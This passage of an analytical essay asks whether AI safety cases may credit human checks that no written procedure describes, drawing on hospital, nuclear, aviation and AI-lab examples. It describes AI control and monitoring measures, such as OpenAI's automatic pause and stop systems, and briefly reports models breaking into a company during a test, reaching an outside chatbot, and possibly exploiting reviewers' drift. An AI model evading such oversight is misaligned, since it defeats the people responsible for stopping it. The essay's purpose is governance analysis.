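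The random sample in the fifth step serves the same purpose as the airport's covert tests, since it checks whether doctors do as well on real errors as on planted ones. The check is rough, but it can expose a large gap in performance between the two. If ten of the month's 10,000 letters are harmful, a sample of 1,000 will contain about one of them. If doctors catch only 60% of the real errors, the sample will contain about eight harmful letters.

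AI developers could use the same approach for some of their own staff. Anthropic's human reviewers wrongly dismissed warnings about flawed training environments. The company could measure how often this happens by adding environments with known flaws to the reviewers' queue. The 16 employees who judged whether a model could replace a junior researcher are harder to test, because nobody can give them a case with a known answer. Anthropic could instead record their predictions and compare them with what each model later did.

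### Objections to relying on measured skill

Measuring people's performance changes it. Airports rely on this effect, because people tend to miss things they rarely see, and false images make apparent threats more common. The 100 planted errors would likewise raise the share of harmful drafts in the hospital from 2% to 3%, and doctors who expect a test will probably read more carefully. The measured catch rate therefore applies only while testing continues, and the hospital could not assume that doctors would keep up the same standard after a three-month trial ended. It could make the programme permanent, but the programme would then be a credited measure itself, and would need staff and a budget that somebody might later cut.

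Doctors may also come to treat the planted errors as the only ones. Buser and colleagues raise this possibility for screeners, who may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it added no false image. They also recommend frequent covert tests, which keep screeners expecting real threats.

Collecting more data does not solve the problem of unforeseen events. The hospital can plant only the kinds of error it knows about, just as operators rehearse only the accidents on their training list. A model update could introduce a new kind of mistake the day after the hospital reports a 95% catch rate. The hospital would then have little evidence of how well doctors catch that mistake until the random samples or family doctors' reports turned up examples.

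The objection most relevant to AI is that operators lose skill when automation is usually right. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument in 1983 that an operator who only monitors an automatic system gets little practice at the work, yet has to take over when something unusual goes wrong. A doctor who writes her own discharge summaries practises deciding what belongs in them. After two years of correcting AI-written drafts, she may be slower to notice what is missing, and a colleague who joined after the hospital bought the tool may never have learned to notice.

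Planted errors would reveal a fall in the catch rate, but they give doctors practice only at correcting drafts. Part 55 addresses the problem more directly by requiring operators to practise running certain systems by hand every year, on the plant or a simulator, as well as work a minimum number of shifts. The hospital could similarly ask each doctor to write a few summaries a month without the tool.

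That would use up some of the time the tool was supposed to save, and careful checking already takes a good deal of it. In simulations covered by *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a drafted note. If discharge summaries took as long, 10,000 a month would take 750 hours of doctors' time. A hospital that allows much less time should measure the catch rate under that limit, because a rate from an unhurried trial would not apply to its wards.

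## What AI laws and developers' own rules require in writing

The EU's AI Act and American state laws on advanced AI require written documentation mainly from developers, who have to describe the oversight a system needs or how they manage severe risks, but rarely the work of particular people. The AI Act would not by itself require the hypothetical hospital to measure how often its doctors catch errors, or to write down how they should check a draft. The state laws would not apply to the hospital at all, because they cover the companies that build the largest models.

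### The EU AI Act

The Act's strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams, and AI safety components in products such as lifts. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Software that only drafts letters may not be high-risk, but for comparison we assume here that the hospital is in the EU and its tool is high-risk.

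Under Article 13, the developer must supply instructions for use that state how accurate the system is, which foreseeable circumstances could make it dangerous, and which human oversight measures it needs. Article 14 lets the developer build an oversight measure into the system or identify one for the deployer to carry out. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, avoid relying on it too much, override its output and stop it.

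If the developer counts on a doctor reading every draft, the instructions must include that step. The hospital's duties are looser. Article 26 requires it to follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". The article also preserves the hospital's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities" in carrying out the oversight measures. The hospital could meet these duties by choosing experienced doctors and letting them check drafts as they see fit.

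A deployer could therefore rely on an undocumented practice, as long as the practice carries out a measure in the instructions, but the developer has to put the measure itself in writing. Article 13 requires the instructions to give the accuracy of the system, not of the person checking it, so the 95% might never appear there. The hospital also doesn't have to show the developer how it will meet each measure, unlike a railway, which must do so for each application condition. Nor must it write a second safety case of the kind DCB0160 requires in England.

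The Act is more specific in a few places. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the deployer generally can't act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Public bodies and some private companies must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it for most of the listed purposes. The assessment must include "a description of the implementation of human oversight measures", the closest the Act comes to requiring deployers to write down what their staff will do.

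### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of work and which other companies build into their products. Developers of the most capable models can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Those that sign its safety chapter write a framework for managing severe risks, then a report on each model for the European Commission's AI Office.

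The report must explain why the model's risks are acceptable and give the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets the Code and California's law. The framework includes the same commitment in nearly the same words.

The Code asks developers to state the conditions under which their safety argument would no longer hold. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case had asked for the same. For example, a developer whose argument depends on one team's habit of close code review should list moving the work to another team among these conditions. This could reveal an unstated premise, but only if the developer thinks of it. The report goes to a regulator, so the programmers whose reviews matter may still not learn that the safety argument depends on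 them. The Code also asks developers to promote a healthy risk culture, but a developer can do that without saying which parts of its safety argument depend on that culture.

A developer could therefore also rely on an undocumented practice under the Code. It would have to defend its conclusion that the risk is acceptable, but it would not have to produce a written procedure for each human action that the conclusion depends on.

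### Three American state laws

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing how they approach catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company responds to critical incidents and how it manages the risk that a model it uses internally will get around human oversight.

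The law requires the company to describe how it "approaches" each subject, which leaves the level of detail to the company. OpenAI's framework, for example, lists several ways the company may detect a safety incident, including automated monitoring, employee reports and user complaints. A written response plan sets out how to assess a possible incident and whom to notify. The plan begins once somebody has identified the possible incident, so the employee's part, noticing that something is wrong, comes before it.

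A company covered by California's law could still rely on an undocumented practice, and the duty to comply with its published framework may even discourage it from documenting one. If it publishes a rule that a senior engineer reads every alert within an hour, it violates the law when the engineer is late, but a violation is much harder to prove if it publishes only that it "monitors its models and responds appropriately". The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so a company risks breaking the law by describing a check that nobody carries out.

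New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state amended it to follow California's law closely, so it allows undocumented practices to much the same extent, but it gives companies only 72 hours to report a serious incident.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. These audits could miss unwritten assumptions if auditors only compare a company's conduct with its published framework, because they would have no reason to look for practices that the framework leaves out. Auditors might find such practices by asking employees how they do the work, as METR tried to do with its assurance checklist at Anthropic.

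### OpenAI's safety cases for training

Unlike these laws, OpenAI's own rules for training call for a written argument before the work continues. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the better attempts. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or nuclear plants.

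卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the process:

1. The training team writes the safety case. It covers how training discourages bad behaviour, how the company contains the model, and how it monitors the model in real time.
2. Another team member writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond.
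3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to verify what it contains.
5. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company starts a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

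A senior leader is directly responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and performance reviews take this into account. According to 卜, OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them and expected to revise them within weeks.

The dissenting report is the step most likely to expose an unstated premise, since its author is supposed to attack the argument. But a colleague writing it may share the training team's assumptions, much as American nuclear companies shared a mistaken belief about the fire rules. If a training run is waiting, the dissenter may also get far less time than the outsiders who reviewed Google DeepMind's case.

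thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a blog post on that week's AI news, welcomed the guidelines but wanted veto power for the board and for technical staff as well, so that it would not rest with one level of management. He also worried about the habit of enumerating risks. Like a railway supplier's application conditions, such a list can leave out whatever its authors did not think of.

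OpenAI's guidelines call for a written argument, but not for written instructions to everyone the argument relies on. A training team might write that "an engineer examines each serious alert" without telling the engineer how. A senior leader, an auditor or the dissenter could object to that omission, but OpenAI leaves that to their judgement.

### What happens when nobody answers an alert

In August 2026, after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI described how staff should respond to warnings from its monitoring software. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, they were "expected to pause the affected activity".

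Under that rule, safety depended on the engineer on duty responding to alerts. If the engineer had fallen asleep when an alert arrived, the model would keep running. Under the September guidelines, the software alerts someone on call and automatically pauses the run if nobody acknowledges the alert within a set time. The safety case no longer has to assume that an engineer will always be awake and attentive, but it does need evidence that the timer works, which the company can get by sending a test alert and ignoring it.

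An automatic pause still depends partly on human judgement. An engineer can acknowledge an alert without understanding it, which presumably stops the timer. A pause also would not have helped with the warnings that Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed, because somebody had responded to them.

OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room that can stop a model without waiting for a person. *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian-language article in The Insider, describes how it works. Every research job has an identifier, and the software that runs the model requests permission from Control Room before producing an answer. If someone has stopped the job, Control Room denies the request. A second model monitors each frontier model in training and can trigger the stop itself. The model's output ends within 35 seconds of the decision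 to intervene. The delay occurs because the software stores permissions for a short time.

If OpenAI's Control Room breaks down, it blocks all requests until it recovers. Mint's *How OpenAI’s New Control Room Will Monitor AI Safety Risk* calls this a "fail-closed design". It covers a case that the designers of the Cambrian line's signalling missed, in which the software behind a safeguard stops. OpenAI had applied the rule to research on its frontier models first and planned to extend it to other models within days. It also keeps checking for models that run outside the system, which matters because Anthropic's biological filters failed in a place the company had not considered.

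The 35 seconds do not include the time it takes to notice a problem. OpenAI says the monitoring model detected an incident in September in which a model in training reached an outside chatbot through the internet's address system. One success is not enough to estimate how many incidents the monitor would miss.

According to The Insider, any research job in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case. Control Room could in principle refuse a job that lacks one, which would make the requirement hard to skip. But it could confirm only that someone had approved a document, not that the people named in the document were doing what it described.

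### From training to deployment

The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the September guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, extends some of the approach to later stages. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment to OpenAI's employees, and external deployment to everyone else. It requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage.

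During research, OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring, and it now trains frontier models without live internet access. Once a model is in use, OpenAI can't isolate it in the same way, so it relies more on the model's disposition to behave well and on controls in the surrounding product. It monitors frontier models in most deployment settings, including all internal settings where the model uses tools.

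A safety review need not be a written argument. OpenAI says only that its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of its own leaders, "may" review the decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the panel recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the result. The framework makes clear who decides, but not what the people using the model are supposed to do.

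In an account of safety work on long-running models, OpenAI describes a monitor that follows everything the model does in a session and looks for signs that it is getting around a user's restriction. The monitor can automatically pause the session and ask the user to examine it, but the user then has to judge whether the model was doing something wrong. A safety case that relied on that judgement would be counting a human check as a safeguard, much like the doctor's check, except that the user, unlike the doctor, gets an alert.

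Outsiders may be able to test some of these arguments. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms Apollo announced. Six Apollo staff will work at OpenAI for four months and examine four claims, including that the company could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to subvert its safeguards. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

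One of the terms could make unwritten practices hard to report. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, and often the only evidence of an informal practice is what people say about it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions. thezvi considers the whole arrangement valuable but weaker than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

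### A dispute over working norms

OpenAI's relations with outside experts were partly a matter of custom, according to three safety researchers whom it dismissed in early October 2026. One of them, Jasmine Wang, had helped lead its safety case programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time". They described the freedom to work closely with outside organisations, under well-defined internal procedures, as a safety mechanism.

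OpenAI gave a different account. It said the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). It also said the breach went beyond what the letter described and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

Outsiders can't settle the disagreement from these statements. If the researchers are right, part of OpenAI's outside scrutiny rested on an informal practice that could change without notice. If OpenAI is right, it had a written policy that some of its safety staff didn't follow. Either way, a safety case that relied on employees consulting outside experts would need attention.

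### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

*All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's rules from that year. Anthropic's policy called for "an affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. Google DeepMind's framework required the company's governance bodies to review and approve a response plan when a model reached an alert threshold. It also called for a safety case before the general release of a model that had reached a critical level of ability.

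Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now makes its safety argument mainly in risk reports that it publishes from time to time. METR could question the company's informal monitoring of channels between models because one of these reports mentioned it, but the monitoring still had no set procedure.

The companies' rules also differ in when they call for a safety case. OpenAI's guidelines call for one before each frontier reinforcement learning run, while Google DeepMind's rules required one only when a model reached a threshold. A threshold saves effort on weak models, but someone has to test properly whether a model has reached it, and the developer may write little about human oversight until then. None of the three companies appears to require a written procedure before a safety case can rely on a human action.

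### Advice to Britain's nuclear regulator

A company that put AI into a British nuclear plant would face a stricter rule, because its site licence already requires written instructions. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has commissioned two studies on how its approach would apply to AI. ONR's *The impact of AI/ML on nuclear regulation* (2021) found that ONR's principles were strong, but that its detailed guidance would need interpretation and further reasoning before inspectors could apply it meaningfully to machine learning.

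Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) helps explain why instructions for supervising an AI system may be hard to write. According to the study, AI applications generally lack a specification of how they should behave, and how they reach decisions is opaque. This makes their hazards very difficult for engineers to analyse, and testing can only partly compensate. An ordinary alarm procedure names a signal and a response. Engineers can't write one for every way a system may go wrong if they can't list those ways in advance.

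Adelard expects that operators may have to act as "intelligent supervisors", who diagnose an AI system's faults from their symptoms as they emerge. This diagnosis depends heavily on tacit skill. The American fire guidance would leave little room for that skill, because it lets operators act only when a procedure calls for it. Adelard recommends that engineers analyse the whole system, including the people, before analysing the AI component, and use human factors methods to help operators trust that component to the right degree.

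The study mostly assumes a model that stops learning before deployment. If the model kept learning, the company would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour was safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. The study also mentions that companies might use generative AI to write safety cases. A case written this way could include a plausible description of operators' work that no operator had read.

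### Plans for a shared standard

AI developers have no common standard for any of this. In late September 2026, thezvi reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to form a standards body by early 2027, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. If the body asks for safety cases, it will have to decide how much information about people those cases must include.

OpenAI's proposals so far concentrate on the models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article of 1 December, describes a plan by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for shared limits on how capable models may become. A company whose model was about to exceed a limit would have to show that it had adequate safeguards, and the criteria for the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor what the model does. Altman and Brockman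 left open who would enforce the limits and what part governments might play.

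## Should a credited measure need a written procedure? The argument and the objections

AI developers who want a common standard for safety cases could adopt a simple rule about people: an action counts only if a current, approved document tells somebody to do it. The argument for this written-procedure standard has three premises:

1. A safety case may credit only what a reviewer can check.
2. A reviewer can't check an unrecorded practice, and the practice can disappear unnoticed when staff or software change.
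3. A written procedure makes the practice checkable at an acceptable cost.

The premises show only that a practice needs some record a reviewer can check, which is weaker than the supporters' conclusion that a credited human action needs a written procedure. For example, the invented hospital could keep a monthly count of the planted errors its doctors catch without telling them how to read a draft. The premises also don't imply that a procedure is enough. Salem had a procedure, and the NRC still found the change inadequately justified.

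### Is a long operating record enough?

A reviewer who can't check a claim has to take the author's word for it, and even honest authors make mistakes. Anthropic corrected its answer about training pressure only after METR asked for details. Britain's nuclear regulator similarly expects its inspectors to make sure that a company has identified everything its safety case requires, including its claims about human action, and can track each item through to the plant (Office for Nuclear Regulation, *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases*, 2022).

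A company whose staff have done a job well for 20 years may object that it has better evidence than any document. The regulator's guide partly supports this, because it lists operating experience and data on human performance as evidence, though it says a key claim usually needs several types. An operating record therefore satisfies the demand for checkable evidence, as long as it includes the chances to fail as well as the failures. For example, if family doctors report two harmful letters to the hospital in a year, ten harmful letters a month could have gone out, or 80 could have gone out with hardly any reported.

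The loss of an RAF Nimrod shows how a long service record can mislead. On 2 September 2006, the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The type had been flying for more than 30 years, and *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway".

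However, the record included warnings that had alarmed nobody. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers. The aircraft had also grown old, and the RAF, which kept postponing their retirement, had been flying them much harder since the late 1990s. Thirty years of flights were therefore weaker evidence about safety in 2006 than they seemed. The same problem arises much sooner with an AI tool. If the supplier updates it every two months, the hospital will never have a long record of the version on its wards.

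### Can anyone check a practice that nobody has written down?

A reviewer can plant errors and count how many the hospital's doctors catch, whatever their instructions. The claim that a reviewer can't check an unrecorded practice is therefore false if taken literally. But the reviewer can't tell from the count why the doctors catch errors, and so can't tell which changes would make them worse at it.

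Suppose doctors catch 95% of harmful errors largely because they read the medicines list first, a habit not recorded in any document. The supplier then moves the list to the end of the draft, and the catch rate falls to 60%. The hospital discovers the fall from the planted errors at the end of the month, after about 70 more harmful letters than usual have gone out. If the reading order had been written in the safety case, somebody could have objected before the update, provided the hospital had told the supplier about it or reviewed the new layout itself.

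A practice can also disappear even when people notice it going. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Nimrod inquiry's report, describes how a team from the Inspectorate of Flight Safety reviewed the fleet in 1998 and warned of low staffing, declining experience and falling morale. In the notes of a meeting two months later, its concerns were dismissed as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The Ministry of Defence then set its logistics organisation a target of cutting costs by 20% in about five years. During the reorganisations that followed, the ministry abolished the post of Chief Engineer RAF, ended full airworthiness audits and lost the inspectorate.

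Posts and audits are formal arrangements, so the ministry presumably had documents describing them, but documents alone did not protect them from people under pressure to save money. A good safety case might have helped, because engineers could have used it to name the claim that would fail if a post were cut. They had no such document in 1998, since work on the Nimrod safety case did not begin until 2001.

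The British military now uses a remedy that takes less work than a full procedure. *MASSC Issue 3*, its manual on aircraft safety cases, says that people should understand when they are "evidence owners", whose routine work supports part of the safety argument, and should have the authority to report weaknesses in that argument. The hospital could begin by telling its doctors, "Our safety case relies on you to catch 19 out of 20 harmful errors." A doctor with no time to read her drafts would then know that she had something to report, although she would still need to be told how to check a draft.

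### How closely do procedures match the work?

A written procedure helps a reviewer check an action only if people follow it, or if the reviewer can tell when they don't. Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, distinguishes work as managers imagine it from work as people do it, and a reviewer who reads only the procedure is checking the first. The two differ because people who write procedures can't foresee every shortage, interruption and unusual case. The intensive care nurses who gave urgent drugs on a spoken order were coping with such conditions.

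In *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (2003), Sidney Dekker described two ways a gap between procedure and practice can cause an accident. Workers may follow a procedure in a situation it doesn't fit, or they may depart from it and make matters worse. Managers who insist on strict compliance reduce harmful departures but make it more likely that somebody will follow the wrong instructions. Dekker recommended that they instead study the gap and help workers learn when and how to adapt. Making that judgement is difficult, as the 737 MAX crews found when they had to recognise which checklist applied while several alerts were going off.

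*Working to rule, or working safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013) reviews research since 1986 on workplace safety rules and finds two views of them. In the first, rules are fixed, comprehensive limits imposed by managers, and violations are bad behaviour to suppress. In the second, experienced operators develop rules locally, and much of their competence is the ability to adapt those rules to circumstances. In a companion paper, Hale and Borys draw on both views and make monitoring and adapting the rules central to managing them.

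The written-procedure standard seems to belong with the first, top-down view, but it can accommodate much of this criticism because it requires a *current* document. A company could revise a procedure whenever staff found a better way of working. But the staff's own way is not always better, as the overfilling at Texas City showed. Critics of procedures give good reasons to doubt that a document describes what people do, but they don't show that people would do better without one.

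A reviewer therefore needs evidence about how the work is done as well as about the written procedure. *MASSC Issue 3* describes having appropriate orders as "only half of the equation". It also calls for evidence that crews follow them, which can come from active supervision and from a unit that checks flying standards.

The manual also points out that a squadron could not truthfully claim that all its aircrew are qualified, because some are still learning, but it could claim that everyone is either qualified or under instruction from somebody who is. The hospital would have to word its claims just as carefully. "The doctor who signs has treated the patient" is probably false on some weekends, so the hospital could instead claim that the doctor either has treated the patient or has the record open, which it could check.

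### What paperwork costs

In *Safety clutter* (2018), Rae and colleagues used the term "clutter" for procedures, documents and activities that people carry out for safety but that don't make work safer. Clutter builds up when companies duplicate a requirement, apply it where it doesn't belong or specify it in too much detail. Adding a form is also easier than removing one, because whoever removes it may be blamed for the next accident.

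A checklist at the hospital could easily become clutter. If it had 12 boxes and each took five seconds, doctors would spend a minute per draft filling it in, or about 167 hours a month for 10,000 drafts. If the hospital allowed no extra time for this, doctors would have less time to read the drafts, and the checklist might lower the catch rate it was meant to protect.

Supporters of the standard can reply that it covers only credited actions, so an action needs no procedure if the safety case would hold without it. A company that applied this test to its existing paperwork might find documents it could drop. The reply works if someone uses the test to remove paperwork, but a cautious manager may find it simpler to write a procedure for everything.

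A safety case can also become clutter, as the Nimrod's did. The aircraft's original manufacturers took nearly four years to prepare it, at a cost of more than £400,000, according to a passage of the inquiry's report in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. None of the engineers or aircrew at the Nimrods' home base helped to write it, and very few knew it existed. Officials accepted it during a slide presentation, although it had not properly dealt with 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed Nimrod XV230. The inquiry concluded that the work had become a paperwork and "tickbox" exercise, according to its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

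Haddon-Cave listed 12 common failings in military safety cases, and several are directly relevant to the written-procedure standard. Outside consultants who knew little about operating the equipment often wrote the safety cases, and auditors tended to examine the process instead of the substance. Similarly, he cited a former railway inspector who had told the public inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and did not check what was happening on the ground.

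This objection is serious because the standard includes an easy check. An auditor can establish in five minutes whether an approved document exists, but may need a week on the wards to find out whether doctors follow it. An auditor with 40 credited actions to cover will be tempted to stop after the easy check. Feakins and colleagues call it "paper safety" when a safety case merely confirms what its authors already believe, and warn that AI developers could make the same mistake.

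Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted to keep them. He recommended that organisations write short, accessible ones themselves, with a major part for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that authors would look for dangers instead of trying to prove a system safe. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence rejected the new name. His advice on authorship would suit procedures equally well, since three doctors who use the drafting tool every day could probably write a better page of instructions than a consultant who has never discharged a patient.

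### What trials of checklists found

Surgery offers some of the best direct evidence on whether written instructions improve people's performance. Three well-known studies in the *New England Journal of Medicine* appear to conflict.

*Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (Arriaga et al., 2013) tested 17 operating-room teams in a total of 106 simulated emergencies, such as a cardiac arrest or massive bleeding. Each team had written checklists for about half of its emergencies and worked from memory in the rest, in random order. Teams missed 6% of the life-saving steps with the checklists and 23% without them.

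Haynes and colleagues introduced a 19-item checklist for routine use at eight hospitals in eight countries and compared patients before and after the change (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, 2009). Staff confirmed items aloud at three points in an operation. Before anaesthesia, for example, they confirmed the patient's identity. Urbach and colleagues made a similar comparison after Ontario's hospitals had adopted surgical checklists (*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, 2014).

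| | Eight hospitals (2009) | Ontario (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Cases before the checklist | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Cases after the checklist | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths, before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications, before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The estimated effect on the odds of death ranged from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, so the checklists may have saved some lives but almost certainly did not halve the death rate there.

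The studies' results differ partly because they measured different things. Arriaga and colleagues counted missed steps, which don't by themselves determine whether a patient survives. They also studied rare emergencies, when people under stress have to recall things they seldom do. A routine checklist mostly asks staff to confirm what they usually do anyway, so it has less room to help. Ontario's hospitals also started with a lower death rate.

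The way hospitals introduced the checklist probably also mattered. The eight hospitals volunteered and had local teams to introduce it, while Ontario's hospitals adopted checklists under pressure from a provincial policy. The Ontario hospitals reported high rates of use, but a nurse can tick every box without anyone else listening. Lucian Leape, a specialist in patient safety, argued in an editorial published with the Ontario study that the most likely explanation was that staff had not really used the checklist.

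Neither study of routine surgery had a comparison group of hospitals that did not use the checklist over the same period. The improvement at the eight hospitals may therefore be partly due to the attention that came with the research, and other changes in Ontario could have hidden a benefit from the checklist or caused the small fall in deaths.

The simulation comes closest of the three to testing the written-procedure standard, because the same teams worked with and without checklists. Its results support writing procedures down for emergencies, but trained people working from memory still completed 77% of the steps, so giving their unwritten actions no credit would be too harsh. Teams missed about four times as many steps without the checklists, whereas SPAR-H multiplies the chance of failure by 50 when there is no procedure. The comparison is rough, since missing one step is not the same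 as failing the whole task.

Reading discharge summaries is more like routine surgery than responding to a cardiac arrest, because the hospital's doctors do it 10,000 times a month and nothing signals that a particular draft is dangerous. So the hospital should expect less from a checklist than the simulation suggests, and Ontario's experience is a reason to measure the catch rate before and after introducing one.

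### What is different about AI

A procedure for opening a valve stays correct until the valve is changed, but instructions for checking an AI tool's output may go out of date whenever the supplier changes the model. If updates arrive every month and the hospital takes six weeks to approve a new document, it will never have a current procedure, and under the strict standard it could never credit its doctors' checks.

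The hospital could avoid this by splitting the procedure in two. One page would list the steps that apply to any version, such as opening the patient's record and comparing the medicines list with the drug chart. A short notice would describe the current version's typical mistakes, and a named doctor could update it within a day.

Many AI systems also have users whom nobody can train. A nuclear plant chooses its operators, tests them and can take them off shift, but anyone can open a public chatbot. A developer can display a warning that answers may be wrong, which a supporter of the standard might call a written instruction, but the developer can't make users read it or find out whether a particular user can spot a false answer. The developer has much better grounds for relying on a block in the software, which works whether or not anyone has read the warning.

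The developer has no control over how its business customers organise their work. Suppose that 300 hospitals use the drafting tool, and each sends out only ten harmful letters a month because its doctors catch 95% of the errors, for a total of 3,000. If 30 of the hospitals stop checking, they will send out 200 each, and the total will rise to 8,700. The number of harmful letters would nearly triple even though 90% of the hospitals were still doing what the developer assumed. The safety case therefore depends mostly on the worst customers, who may also be the least likely to answer the developer's questions. A contract that requires every hospital to report its catch rate would help more than a template procedure that some of them ignore.

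Finally, an AI system can weaken people's checks on it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how a company's staff might come to rely too much on a model and let their safety practices drift, leaving weaknesses that a later model could exploit. The company would have lost its protection earlier, while using a model that seemed trustworthy. A written rule to review the model's code would not prevent this if reviewers gradually spent less time on each change. The company would need to record how long reviews take and how many planted faults reviewers find.

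### Four positions

There are at least four ways to answer these objections, and they have very different consequences for the hospital, whose limit is still 20 harmful letters a month.

Under a rule that **always requires a procedure**, the hospital can't count its doctors' check until it has approved a document. Until then, it has to assume that all 200 harmful drafts go out. Once the document exists, the rule sets no further condition on the 95% figure, so the hospital could claim the next day that only ten harmful letters go out, even if no doctor had changed how she reads. The rule's advantage is that a regulator can apply it the same way to everyone, and a company knows in advance what it has to produce. Feakins and colleagues object more generally to turning safety cases into fixed standards, because the method is supposed to let each company make an argument that suits its own system.

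A regulator could instead **scale its demands to the possible harm**. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case judged how much rigour it needed from the severity of the possible harm, how widely people would be exposed to it and how well they could control it, much as car makers do. The NRC examines operator actions in more depth when the risk is higher. If 40 of the hospital's 200 harmful drafts could cause serious injury, for example through a wrong dose, the hospital would need a written procedure for catching those errors and good evidence that doctors catch them. For the other 160, it could briefly justify relying on the doctors' habits. Until it wrote the procedure, it would count all 40 serious errors and 5% of the other 160, or 48 letters in total.

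This puts effort where it matters most, but somebody has to decide what is serious, and the company that would have to write the procedure has a reason to choose a low rating. The rating may also be wrong. For example, a family doctor's telephone number may seem trivial, but a laboratory may need it to pass on an urgent result.

A stricter option is to **allow unwritten measures only as uncredited margin**. The doctors would still read drafts, but the safety case would have to succeed without counting the errors they catch. The hospital might buy software that compares each draft with the patient's record and blocks 90% of the harmful errors, which would reduce the total to exactly 20. If the doctors then caught 60% of those, only eight letters with harmful errors would go out, and if the doctors became less careful, the hospital would still be within its limit.

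Such an argument is the only one guaranteed to hold if people stop following an informal practice. But it is expensive, and suitable software may not exist. Managers may also be tempted to cut a measure that gets no official credit, which may be why Uber removed the second person from its test cars.

The remaining position is to **require measured results instead of a procedure**. After the doctors had caught 380 of 400 errors planted over four months, the hospital could use the cautious end of the range and claim 15 letters. This is the only one of the four positions that can give tacit skill full credit, because it would not matter whether the doctors had a checklist, a habit or a talent for noticing wrong doses.

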